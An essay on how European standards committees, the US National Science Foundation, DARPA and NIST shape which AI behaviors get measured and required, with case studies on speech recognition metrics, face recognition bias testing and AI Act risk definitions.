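# How standards bodies, science funders and defense research set the agenda for AI behavior

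## Agenda-setting power and the three kinds of institution that hold it

Agenda-setting power is the power to decide which questions people take up and in what words. In artificial intelligence (AI), institutions that sell no AI products hold much of it. Standards bodies write agreed technical documents. Public science funders pay for research, mostly at universities. Defense research agencies pay for work that armed forces may later want to use. Their choices influence what engineers measure, which problems researchers study and what wording counts as a requirement. A regulator or court that later asks whether an AI system behaved acceptably has to work with the resulting measurements, research and wording.

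AI behavior covers what a system does, what it refuses to do, what it discloses and what it leaves to a human. For example, a system that ranks loan applicants for a bank may refuse to score a file with missing documents, may or may not tell applicants that a machine ranked them, and may pass borderline cases to a loan officer. Someone could write a requirement for any of these behaviors, design a test for it or fund research on it. AI behavior does not include how the system's supplier organizes its own staff and paperwork, although a fair amount of writing about AI safety concerns that.

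### Questions that never reach a vote

The idea of agenda-setting power grew out of a dispute about who held influence in New Haven, Connecticut. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied the city's decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and treated the people whose proposals succeeded as the influential ones. They were different people in each area, which was evidence against rule by a single elite. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that people exercise power not only by winning and vetoing proposals but also by keeping a proposal from coming up at all, which a researcher who counts wins and vetoes will miss. They went on to call this nondecision-making, meaning the confining of decisions to "safe" issues by working on a community's values, myths and procedures. According to Baldwin's *The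 Faces of Power Revisited*, their article became the most cited that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005.

In a hypothetical town that depends on one steel mill, the smoke makes people ill. The council could vote on a limit, but nobody proposes one because everybody expects the company to fight it or take the jobs elsewhere. The council therefore never debates or rejects a limit, and anyone who studied only its votes would conclude that smoke was not an issue there.

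This is close to a real case. Matthew Crenson published a study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, in 1971, and the theorist Steven Lukes later used it to ask why steelworkers would put up with poisonous air. Baldwin fairly objects that Lukes kept assuming the workers faced no trade-off between clean air and jobs. If they did face one, some of their silence may have been a choice.

The same caution applies to AI. A safety topic can be missing from a standard or a call for proposals because somebody kept it out, because nobody thought of it, or because the people involved cared more about something else. Its absence alone is therefore weak evidence that somebody excluded it. Telling these causes apart requires a record, such as an early draft that included the topic or a written comment in which someone asked for it.

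*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that Bachrach and Baratz blurred two kinds of nondecision. Some come from covert control by particular people, and others come from a general tilt in how an institution works, which political scientists call the mobilization of bias. The article also concludes that the pair's approach does not help empirical research. That seems too harsh for committees and grant agencies, which leave far more written records than a town where an issue is never raised, but the distinction is useful. European standards committees have this kind of tilt because, by default, they do not pay their experts or cover their travel, so a consumer group that cannot afford to send staff can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude it.

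Baldwin also defends Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Baldwin argues that this definition already covered agenda control and that the dispute was really about what researchers should count. Its breadth is especially useful for describing funders. Bachrach and Baratz were mainly concerned with blocking, but a funder can also put a question on the agenda by paying people to work on it who would otherwise have worked on something else.

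### One body of each kind

The members of CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardization and for electrotechnical standardization, are the national standards organizations of 34 countries. Anyone may propose a standard, though most proposals come through the members. The European Commission can also request standards, as it did for the AI Act, the EU law that leaves much of its technical detail to them. According to CEN and CENELEC's *European Standards*, experts draft a text by consensus, anyone with an interest may comment on it, and the national members cast weighted votes. A draft that needs technical rework and falls short of full approval goes back to the experts and then to a second vote. Once a European project begins, a rule called standstill requires members to stop their own national work on the same subject. Whoever defines the project's scope therefore also decides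 what 34 national bodies can't work on separately for several years.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research that scientists propose. It publishes solicitations that state what it will fund and how it will judge proposals. A program officer organizes the review and recommends which projects to fund. Until recently, NSF's guide to this process gave three to ten outside experts as the usual number of reviewers per proposal. In December 2025, a staff memo from NSF (2025) lowered the minimum to two reviews, let an employee write one of them in rare cases, and allowed program officers to recommend an award without a panel discussion. NSF attributed the changes to a smaller workforce and the backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. The changes give the program officer's judgment more weight.

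The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US defense department, chooses a problem first and then looks for teams to solve it. In *Program Management at DARPA*, Jackel (2019) describes running robotics programs there. He proposed three programs after about six months of learning the field, and the agency's director made the final decision on them. The calls for proposals typically drew five to ten times as many submissions as he could fund. A handful of government employees ranked the submissions, and the director funded them in order until the money ran out. This is one former manager's account, from a talk he gave in 2014, so the details may have changed.

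| | CEN and CENELEC | NSF | DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National standards bodies vote on a text that experts draft | A program officer recommends after review; a division director concurs | A program manager designs the program; the agency's director approves it |
| What comes out | A document | A grant for a researcher's own proposal | A program in which several teams pursue the agency's goal |
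| What force it has | Voluntary for companies, but it can give them a legal presumption of compliance | It binds only the recipient | It binds only the funded teams, which must meet milestones to continue |
| How long it takes | 6.1 years on average from request to legal citation (2024) | About ten months from call to award (2023 timeline) | Varies; one large robotics program ran from 2012 to 2015 |
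| Who can overrule | The European Commission, over legal effect | The division director, senior leadership or the grants office | The agency's director |

The table lists harmonised standards as voluntary, but following them gives companies a legal advantage. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2025) explain in *Standard Setting* that authorities and courts presume that a company following such a standard complies with the matching part of the law. A company may instead interpret the law for itself, but then it gets no presumption. I expect a firm with a cautious legal department would feel considerable pressure to follow the standard.

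CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* (2026) divides the six years into an average of 1.7 years for the Commission to prepare a request, 3.1 years for drafting (4.4 if the text builds on an international standard), and 1.2 years for submission and citation. The two organizations use these figures to argue that about half the time is outside their control, a conclusion that clearly serves their interests. Still, they draft European standards with no legal role in only 2.6 or 2.7 years, so the link to law does seem to slow the process. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut the average from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). NSF's timeline (2023) is much shorter, allowing 90 days for writing proposals, six months for review and the division director's concurrence,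 and 30 days for processing the award.

Under *Formal objections to harmonised standards*, an article of the EU's standardization regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard falls short of the law it is meant to support. The Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal. It can ask for a revision, but the article gives it no power to rewrite the standard. An evaluation of the regulation, in a document from the Council of the EU, describes the objection system as "too long, cumbersome and inefficient".

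### How a safety priority gets lost

Suppose some researchers want AI systems to stop and hand over to a human whenever they are unsure. An institution can lose that priority in three ways.

A topic may never get onto the agenda because no national body proposes it, NSF's solicitation does not mention it, and no DARPA program manager thinks it would make a good program. A working group can also drop a topic during drafting. Pouget and colleagues describe how a group may settle a dispute by leaving out the controversial material, even if the standard then no longer covers everything the Commission requested. This is hard for outsiders to observe because confidentiality rules forbid the experts to reveal their discussions or working drafts. The European Ombudsman has taken up concerns about this secrecy in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*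 (2026), dated November 27.

The priority may instead get onto the list in a form that is easier to measure. "Hands over when unsure" could become "has a documented procedure for handing over", which an auditor can check without ever running the system. The AI Act leaves room for this kind of change. It requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", so someone has to decide who must find it acceptable and how to judge it. Food safety experts can set a number, such as a maximum lead content in parts per million. Pouget and colleagues doubt that AI experts can do the same, because the field is so varied and has no comparable history of products to learn from. They expect standards that describe a process and rely on expert judgment. That may well be the best option for now, and a good process can catch problems that a bad number would miss. But a company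 can follow the process and still produce a system that does not hand over when it should. EN 18286:2026, a harmonised standard for high-risk AI that the Commission cited in October 2026, deals with quality management, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

Finally, an institution may adopt the priority in full but then fail to fund the work or publish the result. The Commission asked for its AI standards by April 30, 2025. The committee missed the deadline, which had no automatic consequence, and the request stayed in force. Until the Commission cites a finished standard, nobody can use it to claim a presumption of compliance. In research funding, Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, reports that draft NSF rules from July 2026 would send funding recommendations through a review by senior leadership and let the agency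 end an award because of "changes in priorities". Under such rules, researchers could win approval for a safety project, start work and then lose their funding without having done anything wrong.

### The objection that companies decide

One possible objection is that these institutions matter little, because AI companies decide how their models behave. A developer trains a model on examples and graded answers until it tends to respond the way the company wants. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish their own rules for how their models should behave. If a chatbot refuses to help with a burglary, people at the company trained it to refuse, without a vote by any outside committee.

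The standards are voluntary, and an average harmonised standard takes six years, during which developers can replace a leading model several times. Companies also have a strong position inside the standards bodies. USSC's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) finds that the private sector still leads most standards work in many Western countries, and Pouget and colleagues record the criticism that well-resourced technology companies dominate the European process. If that criticism is right, companies hold some of the power that seems to belong to standards bodies.

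Public texts already influence AI companies' internal rules. The EU has a code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, explains that providers must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking serious risks, and must describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements influence what a company writes down and how it organizes itself, but they are much weaker evidence of influence over what a model says to a user. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but this does not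 show that any model changed.

The objection would gain support if companies settled some behavior first and a standard copied it afterwards, or if a public requirement took effect and the models did not change. It would lose support if a developer changed a model because of what a government test found, if the wording of a company's rule came from a public standard, or if a method that companies use to train or test their models began with an NSF grant or a DARPA program. Timing alone would not settle any of these cases, since a company may tighten a rule the month after a government test for reasons of its own. A test report, draft or release note that connects the public decision to the change in the model would be stronger evidence.

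## How shared government tests defined good performance

AI companies usually announce a new model with a table of scores on shared tests. This practice owes a lot to a DARPA program of the 1980s. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits the program's manager, Charles Wayne, with tests so successful that public rankings later became commonplace in research on speech, language, computer vision and machine learning. According to the paper, no other kind of program in the field could have won American funding at the time. Funders had lost patience with language technology, largely because of two documents from the 1960s. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote one and chaired the committee that produced the other.

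### Pierce's two attacks

By 1963 the Department of Defense, the CIA and NSF had funded machine translation research for about a decade, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Pierce. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two possible reasons for the government to fund such work. The research could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise to cut costs or meet an operational need soon. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly funded the work for the second, practical reason, and it judged the field by that standard.

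Most of the committee's conclusions follow from that decision. The members asked whether the US government needed more translation, mainly from Russian, and found that it did not. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," they wrote in *The Crucial Problems of Translation*, a chapter of their National Academies report. In one survey, 76% of the papers listed in *Physics Abstracts* were already in English. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Air Force's translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the final text, while outside contractors took at least 65.

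Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the committee ignored commercial users and every source language except Russian. He also faults it for comparing samples from four systems, which had translated unprepared scientific text, with sentences from a 1954 demonstration. The demonstration looked better, but its builders had designed it for a restricted set of sentences. Hutchins still agrees with the committee that the translations were poor and that the money had bought little.

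According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years. He warns against exaggerating this, because several government-funded projects had stopped before the report came out and others, at Wayne State University and the University of Texas, continued into the 1970s. The committee still wanted some research on language to continue. Its first recommendation was to support practical methods for evaluating translations, though people mostly forgot this and remembered the report's attack on machine translation. Pierce separately asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, preferably from NSF.

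Pierce turned to speech recognition in 1969, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. The letter's abstract, reproduced in IEEE (2021), begins, "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous." Pierce argued that people understand speech largely by guessing from what they know about the language and the subject, so a general speech recognizer would need something like a native speaker's knowledge. He also complained that researchers had produced no solid knowledge because they were collecting experiences instead of running experiments.

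Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, which borrows the letter's title, connects this view to a halt in speech recognition research at Bell Labs, which resumed several years later. The letter's effect on DARPA is less clear. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, write that it damaged funding for speech technology, but also note that one large program continued until the mid-1970s. DARPA then stopped funding such research for ten years. The letter can't fully explain that gap, because it was written in 1969, about six years before the gap began.

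### The common task method

Wayne's program began around 1986. Pierce had complained that nobody could tell what speech researchers were achieving, and Wayne's answer was to have somebody else measure it. That job went to the US government's measurement agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and until 1988 the National Bureau of Standards. The arrangement became known as the common task method, and it has five steps:

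1. The funder defines a task narrowly enough to score. An early task was to transcribe sentences that people read aloud on a restricted subject, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.
2. Every team receives the same data to build its system with, in this case recordings and their correct transcripts.
3. A neutral party keeps other recordings back. The teams run their systems on these without seeing the transcripts.
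4. The neutral party computes a score, using a metric that everyone knew beforehand.
5. The teams see all the scores side by side and meet to explain what they changed and how much it helped. They may also argue about the metric or the data, and the next round can take this into account.

A team in such a program can't choose its own test or leave out the recordings on which its system did badly, so rivals can check its claim to have built a better recognizer. Each team also has to explain to the others what worked, which spreads ideas. Cieri and colleagues add that the shared data attract researchers whom nobody is paying to work on the problem. A funder can therefore set the agenda for far more people than it pays.

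AAAI, a professional association of AI researchers, published a history of the field by Mark Liberman and Wayne himself. Its summary credits DARPA's clear numerical targets, multiyear funding and the common task method with producing the core technologies. Wayne is not a neutral judge of his own program. The summary also mentions growing datasets and rapidly increasing computing power, and it is hard to know how much the method would have achieved without them. But speech recognition improved greatly under the method, and the work Pierce criticized had not given funders a comparable way to measure progress.

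In the early 1990s, even the largest companies could not easily afford enough recordings and texts, and universities risked being shut out. With DARPA's support, the University of Pennsylvania founded the Linguistic Data Consortium in 1992 to collect and share them. By 2022, its catalog held more than 900 datasets in 107 languages and dialects. The consortium collected much of this material for particular government programs, so a language that no agency needed was less likely to get a dataset, and it was hard to hold a shared test in a language without one.

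### What a word error rate leaves out

The usual metric for speech recognition is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's output with the correct transcript and counts the words that the system replaced (S), dropped (D) or added (I). It then divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "do not open the valve until the pressure drops", which is nine words. Recognizer A transcribes it as "do open the valve until the pressure drops", dropping one word, so its error rate is 1/9, or 11%. Recognizer B transcribes it as "do not open a valve until pressure drops", replacing one word and dropping another, so its error rate is 2/9, or 22%. B's error rate is twice as high, but a technician who followed A's version could cause an accident.

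The scorer has to make choices even in this simple case. B's "a" could count as one replaced word, or as one dropped word plus one added word. NIST's software for the DARPA tests gave a replacement a penalty of 4 and a dropped or added word a penalty of 3 each, then chose the alignment with the lowest total. One replacement (4) beats a drop plus an addition (6), so B gets one error for that word. This rule is sensible, and it was the same for every team.

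The metric also rewards guessing. Suppose a recognizer has a 30% chance of guessing a mumbled word correctly. Leaving a blank counts as one error, while guessing produces 0.7 errors on average. A team that wants to win should therefore make its system guess every time, however low the odds, though a doctor dictating a dose would probably prefer the blank. Choosing a metric that gave no credit for admitting uncertainty was enough to create this incentive, even if nobody at DARPA or NIST opposed systems that admit it.

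Averaging can also hide poor performance for some speakers. If a recognizer gets 5% of words wrong for 90% of speakers and 40% wrong for the other 10%, its overall error rate is 8.5%, assuming everyone says the same number of words. That rate looks decent and gives no sign of a particular problem.

Word error rate is still a reasonable metric for improving dictation, and a program can add a second metric, but in practice researchers tend to put most of their effort into the main score. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, warned that DARPA's controlled laboratory evaluations rested on very strong assumptions. Church, who had campaigned for data-driven language research in the 1990s, came to worry about its success. Few papers had an evaluation section early in that decade, but most had one ten years later. He wrote that he and his colleagues had wanted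 to make room for their kind of work, but "now there is no longer much room for anything else." Church and Hestness still prefer evaluation to what they describe as the alternative, debates that the highest-paid person wins.

### Face recognition and the average that hid a gap

NIST used much the same method for face recognition. In its Face Recognition Vendor Test, developers submitted their software and NIST ran it on photographs the developers had not seen. The headline results were for overall accuracy. In 2018, for example, NIST reported that the best software failed in 0.2% of searches through a large database of faces, down from 4% in 2014.

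NIST already knew that the averages hid differences between groups. In its 2002 test, the leading systems had identified men more often than women, and older people more often than younger ones. In 2011 the NIST researcher Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that algorithms from East Asia did relatively better on East Asian faces and Western algorithms on white faces. The question was therefore partly on NIST's agenda, but a vendor could still top the ranking without reducing these differences.

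Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made the gaps much harder to ignore with "Gender Shades" (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and grouped them by gender and by lighter or darker skin. They used the photographs to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender. The products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

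Buolamwini and Gebru also found that about 80% of the people pictured in IJB-A, a NIST benchmark that researchers had been using to test such systems, had lighter skin. A system could do very badly on darker-skinned women and still score well because the benchmark included so few of them.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, after the three companies had released new versions. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which "Gender Shades" had not covered, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group. This is fairly strong evidence that companies work on what someone publicly scores, although five companies are a small sample, and Amazon and Kairos may have differed from the others all along. In this case, the scoring helped people whom the earlier tests had neglected.

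In December 2019, NIST published its own large study, by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US police mugshots, photographs from visa and immigration applications, and pictures from border crossings. The researchers correctly pointed out that "Gender Shades" had tested how well software guesses someone's gender, which is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. People had wrongly cited "Gender Shades" as a measurement of face recognition.

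A face recognition system makes a false negative error when it fails to match two photographs of the same person, so a traveler might have to try the passport gate again. It makes a false positive error when it matches photographs of two different people, so a stranger might unlock someone's phone or the police might question the wrong person. NIST found that for many algorithms that compare one photograph with another, false positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three.

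In the application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were also higher for women than for men. A number of algorithms from China instead had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data may matter, though NIST could not test this without access to that data. The best algorithms had much smaller gaps between groups, so large gaps were not inevitable. A buyer who knew only a product's overall accuracy could not tell whether its gaps were large or small.

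The study covered only software that developers chose to submit, and Amazon, whose software some US police had used, did not take part. In 2023 NIST divided the vendor test into two programs, one for recognizing people and one for analyzing faces, for instance by estimating age. Developers can submit recognition software on a continuing basis. Outside researchers pushed demographic differences in accuracy onto the agenda, and NIST now routinely publishes error rates by sex, age and region of birth along with the overall results.

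### The 2026 AI evaluation platform

On July 27, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a similar service for AI models in general, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). It keeps the neutral scorer, hidden test data, known metrics and public ranking. The main change is who defines the tasks. Under Wayne a DARPA program manager did most of this. In its road map for AITE (2026), NIST instead invites outside "data providers" to supply an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. "Model providers" submit the models. Both take part voluntarily, and NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

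NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three AITE tests, which concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons), human genetics and public safety. NIST's *AITE Test Results* opened with scores for one unnamed example model. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Metric | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
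| Quantum dots | Look at part of a measurement chart and give the probability that it shows no dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 |
| Genome variants | Look at an image of a stretch of genome and decide whether a list of variants is entirely correct | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.56 |
| Public safety events | Look at three video frames and answer yes or no: is there evidence of an event? | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.07 |

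Random guessing would score about 0.50 on the genome test, so the example model did slightly worse than chance. This result is useful to a laboratory deciding whether to rely on such a model, but a company would be unlikely to publicize it.

The public safety test shows how much a metric can decide. A model can miss a real event, or it can raise a false alarm that wastes a dispatcher's time. The test specification (NIST, 2026) makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that 1% of scenes contain an event. After rescaling, this gives:

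score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

The 1,980 comes from 20 × 0.99 / 0.01. A model that always answers "no" misses every event and scores 1. With 3,000 trials, one false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the score. The example model could therefore score 0.07 only if it raised no false alarms, unless NIST used a different formula from the published one.

Suppose a hypothetical model called Cautious misses 30% of events and never raises a false alarm, while another called Alert misses only 5% but raises a false alarm in 1% of the scenes where nothing is happening. Under NIST's weights, Cautious scores 0.30 and Alert scores 19.85, and the lower score wins. If a miss counted 20 times as much as a false alarm, the multiplier on the false alarm rate would be 4.95 instead of 1,980. Cautious would still score 0.30, but Alert would score 0.10 and win.

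A heavy penalty for false alarms can be justified, since dispatchers may stop paying attention to a system that raises too many. But the formula already accounts for the rarity of events, and the factor of 20 is a further adjustment. The specification gives no reason for choosing 20. People who live near the cameras might well want a different number, but they can't see from a ranking on a website that there was a choice. NIST did at least publish the formula, so anyone can redo the calculation and object.

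The tests leave out most of what people usually mean by AI safety. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis", but NIST's documents describe it as a test of performance. None of the first three tasks measures whether a model refuses a dangerous request, deceives its user or tells people they are dealing with a machine. The government tests the hacking abilities of the most advanced models separately, against classified benchmarks. The public safety task does not allow a model to answer "not sure". Its videos are scripted, so performance on real emergencies may differ. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

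NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out a program to evaluate the risks and impacts of AI, including possible harms from the point of view of the people affected. Some of its tests were meant to describe unsafe behavior in particular applications. In August 2026, NIST published a draft framework that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), would help organizations build their own AI tests instead of relying on one test for everybody. A hospital, for example, could then measure what it cares about, but its results would be harder to compare with those of other organizations, and comparison was much of the point of the common task method.

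AITE gives outsiders a way to change what it measures. A research group that wants models to hand over to a human when unsure could offer NIST a dataset of ambiguous cases and a metric that rewards handing over. The group would have to pay for collecting the cases and get experts to agree on when a model should have handed over. In the early phases, NIST will choose among data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests. Yes-or-no questions about images are easy to add, but a handover test would probably take more work, so it may have to wait even if everyone at NIST thinks it is a good idea.

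## How standards committees turn legal duties into requirements

Researchers who want AI systems to hand over to a human when unsure could also try to get this into a technical standard, probably starting with one of two committees. SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) writes AI standards for ISO and IEC, the international standards organizations for general and electrical technology. JTC 21 writes them for CEN and CENELEC. In July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

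In both committees' texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An auditor can check whether a company follows "The system shall pass a case to a human when its confidence falls below 80%", but "The provider should consider when to involve a human" creates no obligation. Only requirements can support a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an expert active in both committees who blamed the technology industry for keeping many ISO/IEC texts as recommendations and said that "requirements cost industry a lot of money."

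### From proposal to publication

A standard begins as a proposal for a new project. At SC 42, a national standards body usually makes the proposal, though the committee's secretariat and some outside organizations may also do so. Under the ISO and IEC rules, two-thirds of the national bodies that vote must approve the project, and in a large committee at least five must promise to send experts.

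In Europe, a board above the committee can also stop new topics. On September 30, 2025, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC postponed every new JTC 21 proposal without a direct link to the Commission's request for AI Act standards. The pause lasts until the working groups have dealt with the public comments on the requested standards, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21. The board acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals met a market need, but it put the requested standards first because they were late.

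Once a project is approved, a working group of experts writes the text. National bodies nominate the experts, but the experts speak for themselves and their employers. The group often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such companies "can set the frame". An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

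The working group decides by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The convenor, who runs the working group's meetings, judges whether an objection is substantial and whether the people making it are important enough. Consensus can also look broader than it is. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

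National bodies vote on the finished draft. Each forms its position in a "mirror committee" of domestic companies, officials, academics and others, and its delegates must convey that position. An international draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In Europe, national bodies normally vote during the public enquiry, when outsiders can also comment, and then hold a formal vote on the experts' revised text.

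Organizations without a national delegation can take part as liaison members. ECOS, an environmental coalition that works on standards, sets out the rules in *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025). At ISO and IEC, an organization must apply to each committee separately, and the committee votes on whether to admit it. A liaison member may comment on drafts and contribute to the technical work but cannot vote. *European standardization in flux*, by Hennessy and Mügge, reports that some ISO and IEC committees have rejected applications from ETUC, ECOS and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. SC 42 has been more welcoming. ISO lists ETUC, Small Business Standards, Consumers International and the European Commission among the committee's liaisons.

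European law gives such groups more support. Four organizations, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, have a right to join CEN and CENELEC committees, and they receive EU money for their work. They have no vote either, so the national bodies can overrule even a persuasive expert from a trade union.

### What the Commission asks for

The Commission issued its request for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and amended it in 2025. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and procedures for checking compliance. This list is a large part of the agenda, and Commission officials negotiate it with the standards organizations, civil society groups and national experts before issuing the request. The request then needs acceptance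 from CEN and CENELEC.

After that, the Commission cannot formally decide what the text says, but it can influence the result in other ways. The European Commission (2025) said it was involved in the AI standards "much more than usual". Seven of its officials are registered observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law and comment on drafts without voting. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission usually relies on outside consultants to assess finished standards, but it chose to assess these itself.

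The European Commission will not cite a standard that fails this assessment. It listed some of the criteria in its reply to the Ombudsman. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. The last criterion is especially hard for AI standards to meet, because many of them are mostly about companies.

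A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act, but it is not immune from enforcement. If a national authority finds that a compliant system still endangers people's health, safety or rights, the authority must, under the Act, require the company to act. The authority first has to notice the problem, though, and the presumption favors the company.

### Two meanings of risk

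Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand.

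ISO 31000, the general ISO standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organization that uses the standard, and the effect can be good or bad. SC 42's guidance on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, builds on ISO 31000.

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks loan applicants, and finds that it wrongly rejects 300 people a year because illness left gaps in their work history. The company expects few of them to complain and estimates that lawsuits and bad publicity would cost €60,000 a year. Fixing the system would cost €200,000 a year. If the company's objective is profit, it can record the problem as a €60,000 risk under the ISO definition and accept it. Under Article 9, the company has to start from the harm to the 300 applicants. If a redesign is technically feasible, the company can't reject it on the grounds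 that lawsuits would cost less.

A company can make equal treatment one of its objectives, and then the two approaches may lead to the same decision, but ISO 31000 leaves this choice to the company. ISO and IEC had an alternative in Guide 51, their guide for writing product safety standards, which defines risk much as the AI Act does, by the probability and severity of harm. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework also covers harm to people as well as to organizations. SC 42 nevertheless used the management definition for years. According to the expert who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, nobody challenged it there until the issue came up in JTC 21, where the text would have legal effect.

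JTC 21's experts challenged the ISO definition of risk as inadequate for the AI Act, according to Hennessy and Mügge, who interviewed two of them. The Commission agreed, writing that ISO understands risk as organizational risk rather than risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 is therefore writing a European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228 ("prEN" marks a draft), instead of adopting the international guidance.

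The working group drafting the risk management standard set aside contributions toward a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main text sooner. In December 2025 ETUC reported that the group would return to the catalogue as a separate project in 2026. By July, JTC 21's list of projects included a technical report called "Check List for AI Risks Management", which looks like the same project. Technical reports contain information rather than requirements, so if that plan holds, a company could satisfy the standard without working through the list. The standard would then depend more on each company's ability to think of the risks itself. Still, there is a case for keeping such a list out of the standard, since it would soon be out of date and companies might not look for risks beyond it.

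The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, raises a similar problem about whose view counts. Its description in late 2025 said it covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the AI Act. The reference to the Act may bring in the views of people harmed by the bias, but the description mentions only the company that builds the system and the organization that uses it, not the applicant, patient or employee whom the system judges.

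### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in 2023, is a management-system standard, so certification covers how an organization runs its processes, not how its product behaves. To be certified, a company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, assess how its systems affect people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that it does these things.

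The managers of a company whose chatbot answers questions about medicines might decide to accept up to 5% wrong answers about doses. If they test the chatbot, find that 4% are wrong, record the result and schedule another test for next year, the company could pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. An auditor may well question the 5% limit, but the standard contains no error rate to compare it with.

Such a certificate doesn't show a buyer whether the chatbot is safe, but it still has some value. A company that has to test, record and assign responsibility is more likely to notice the 4% than one that never looks.

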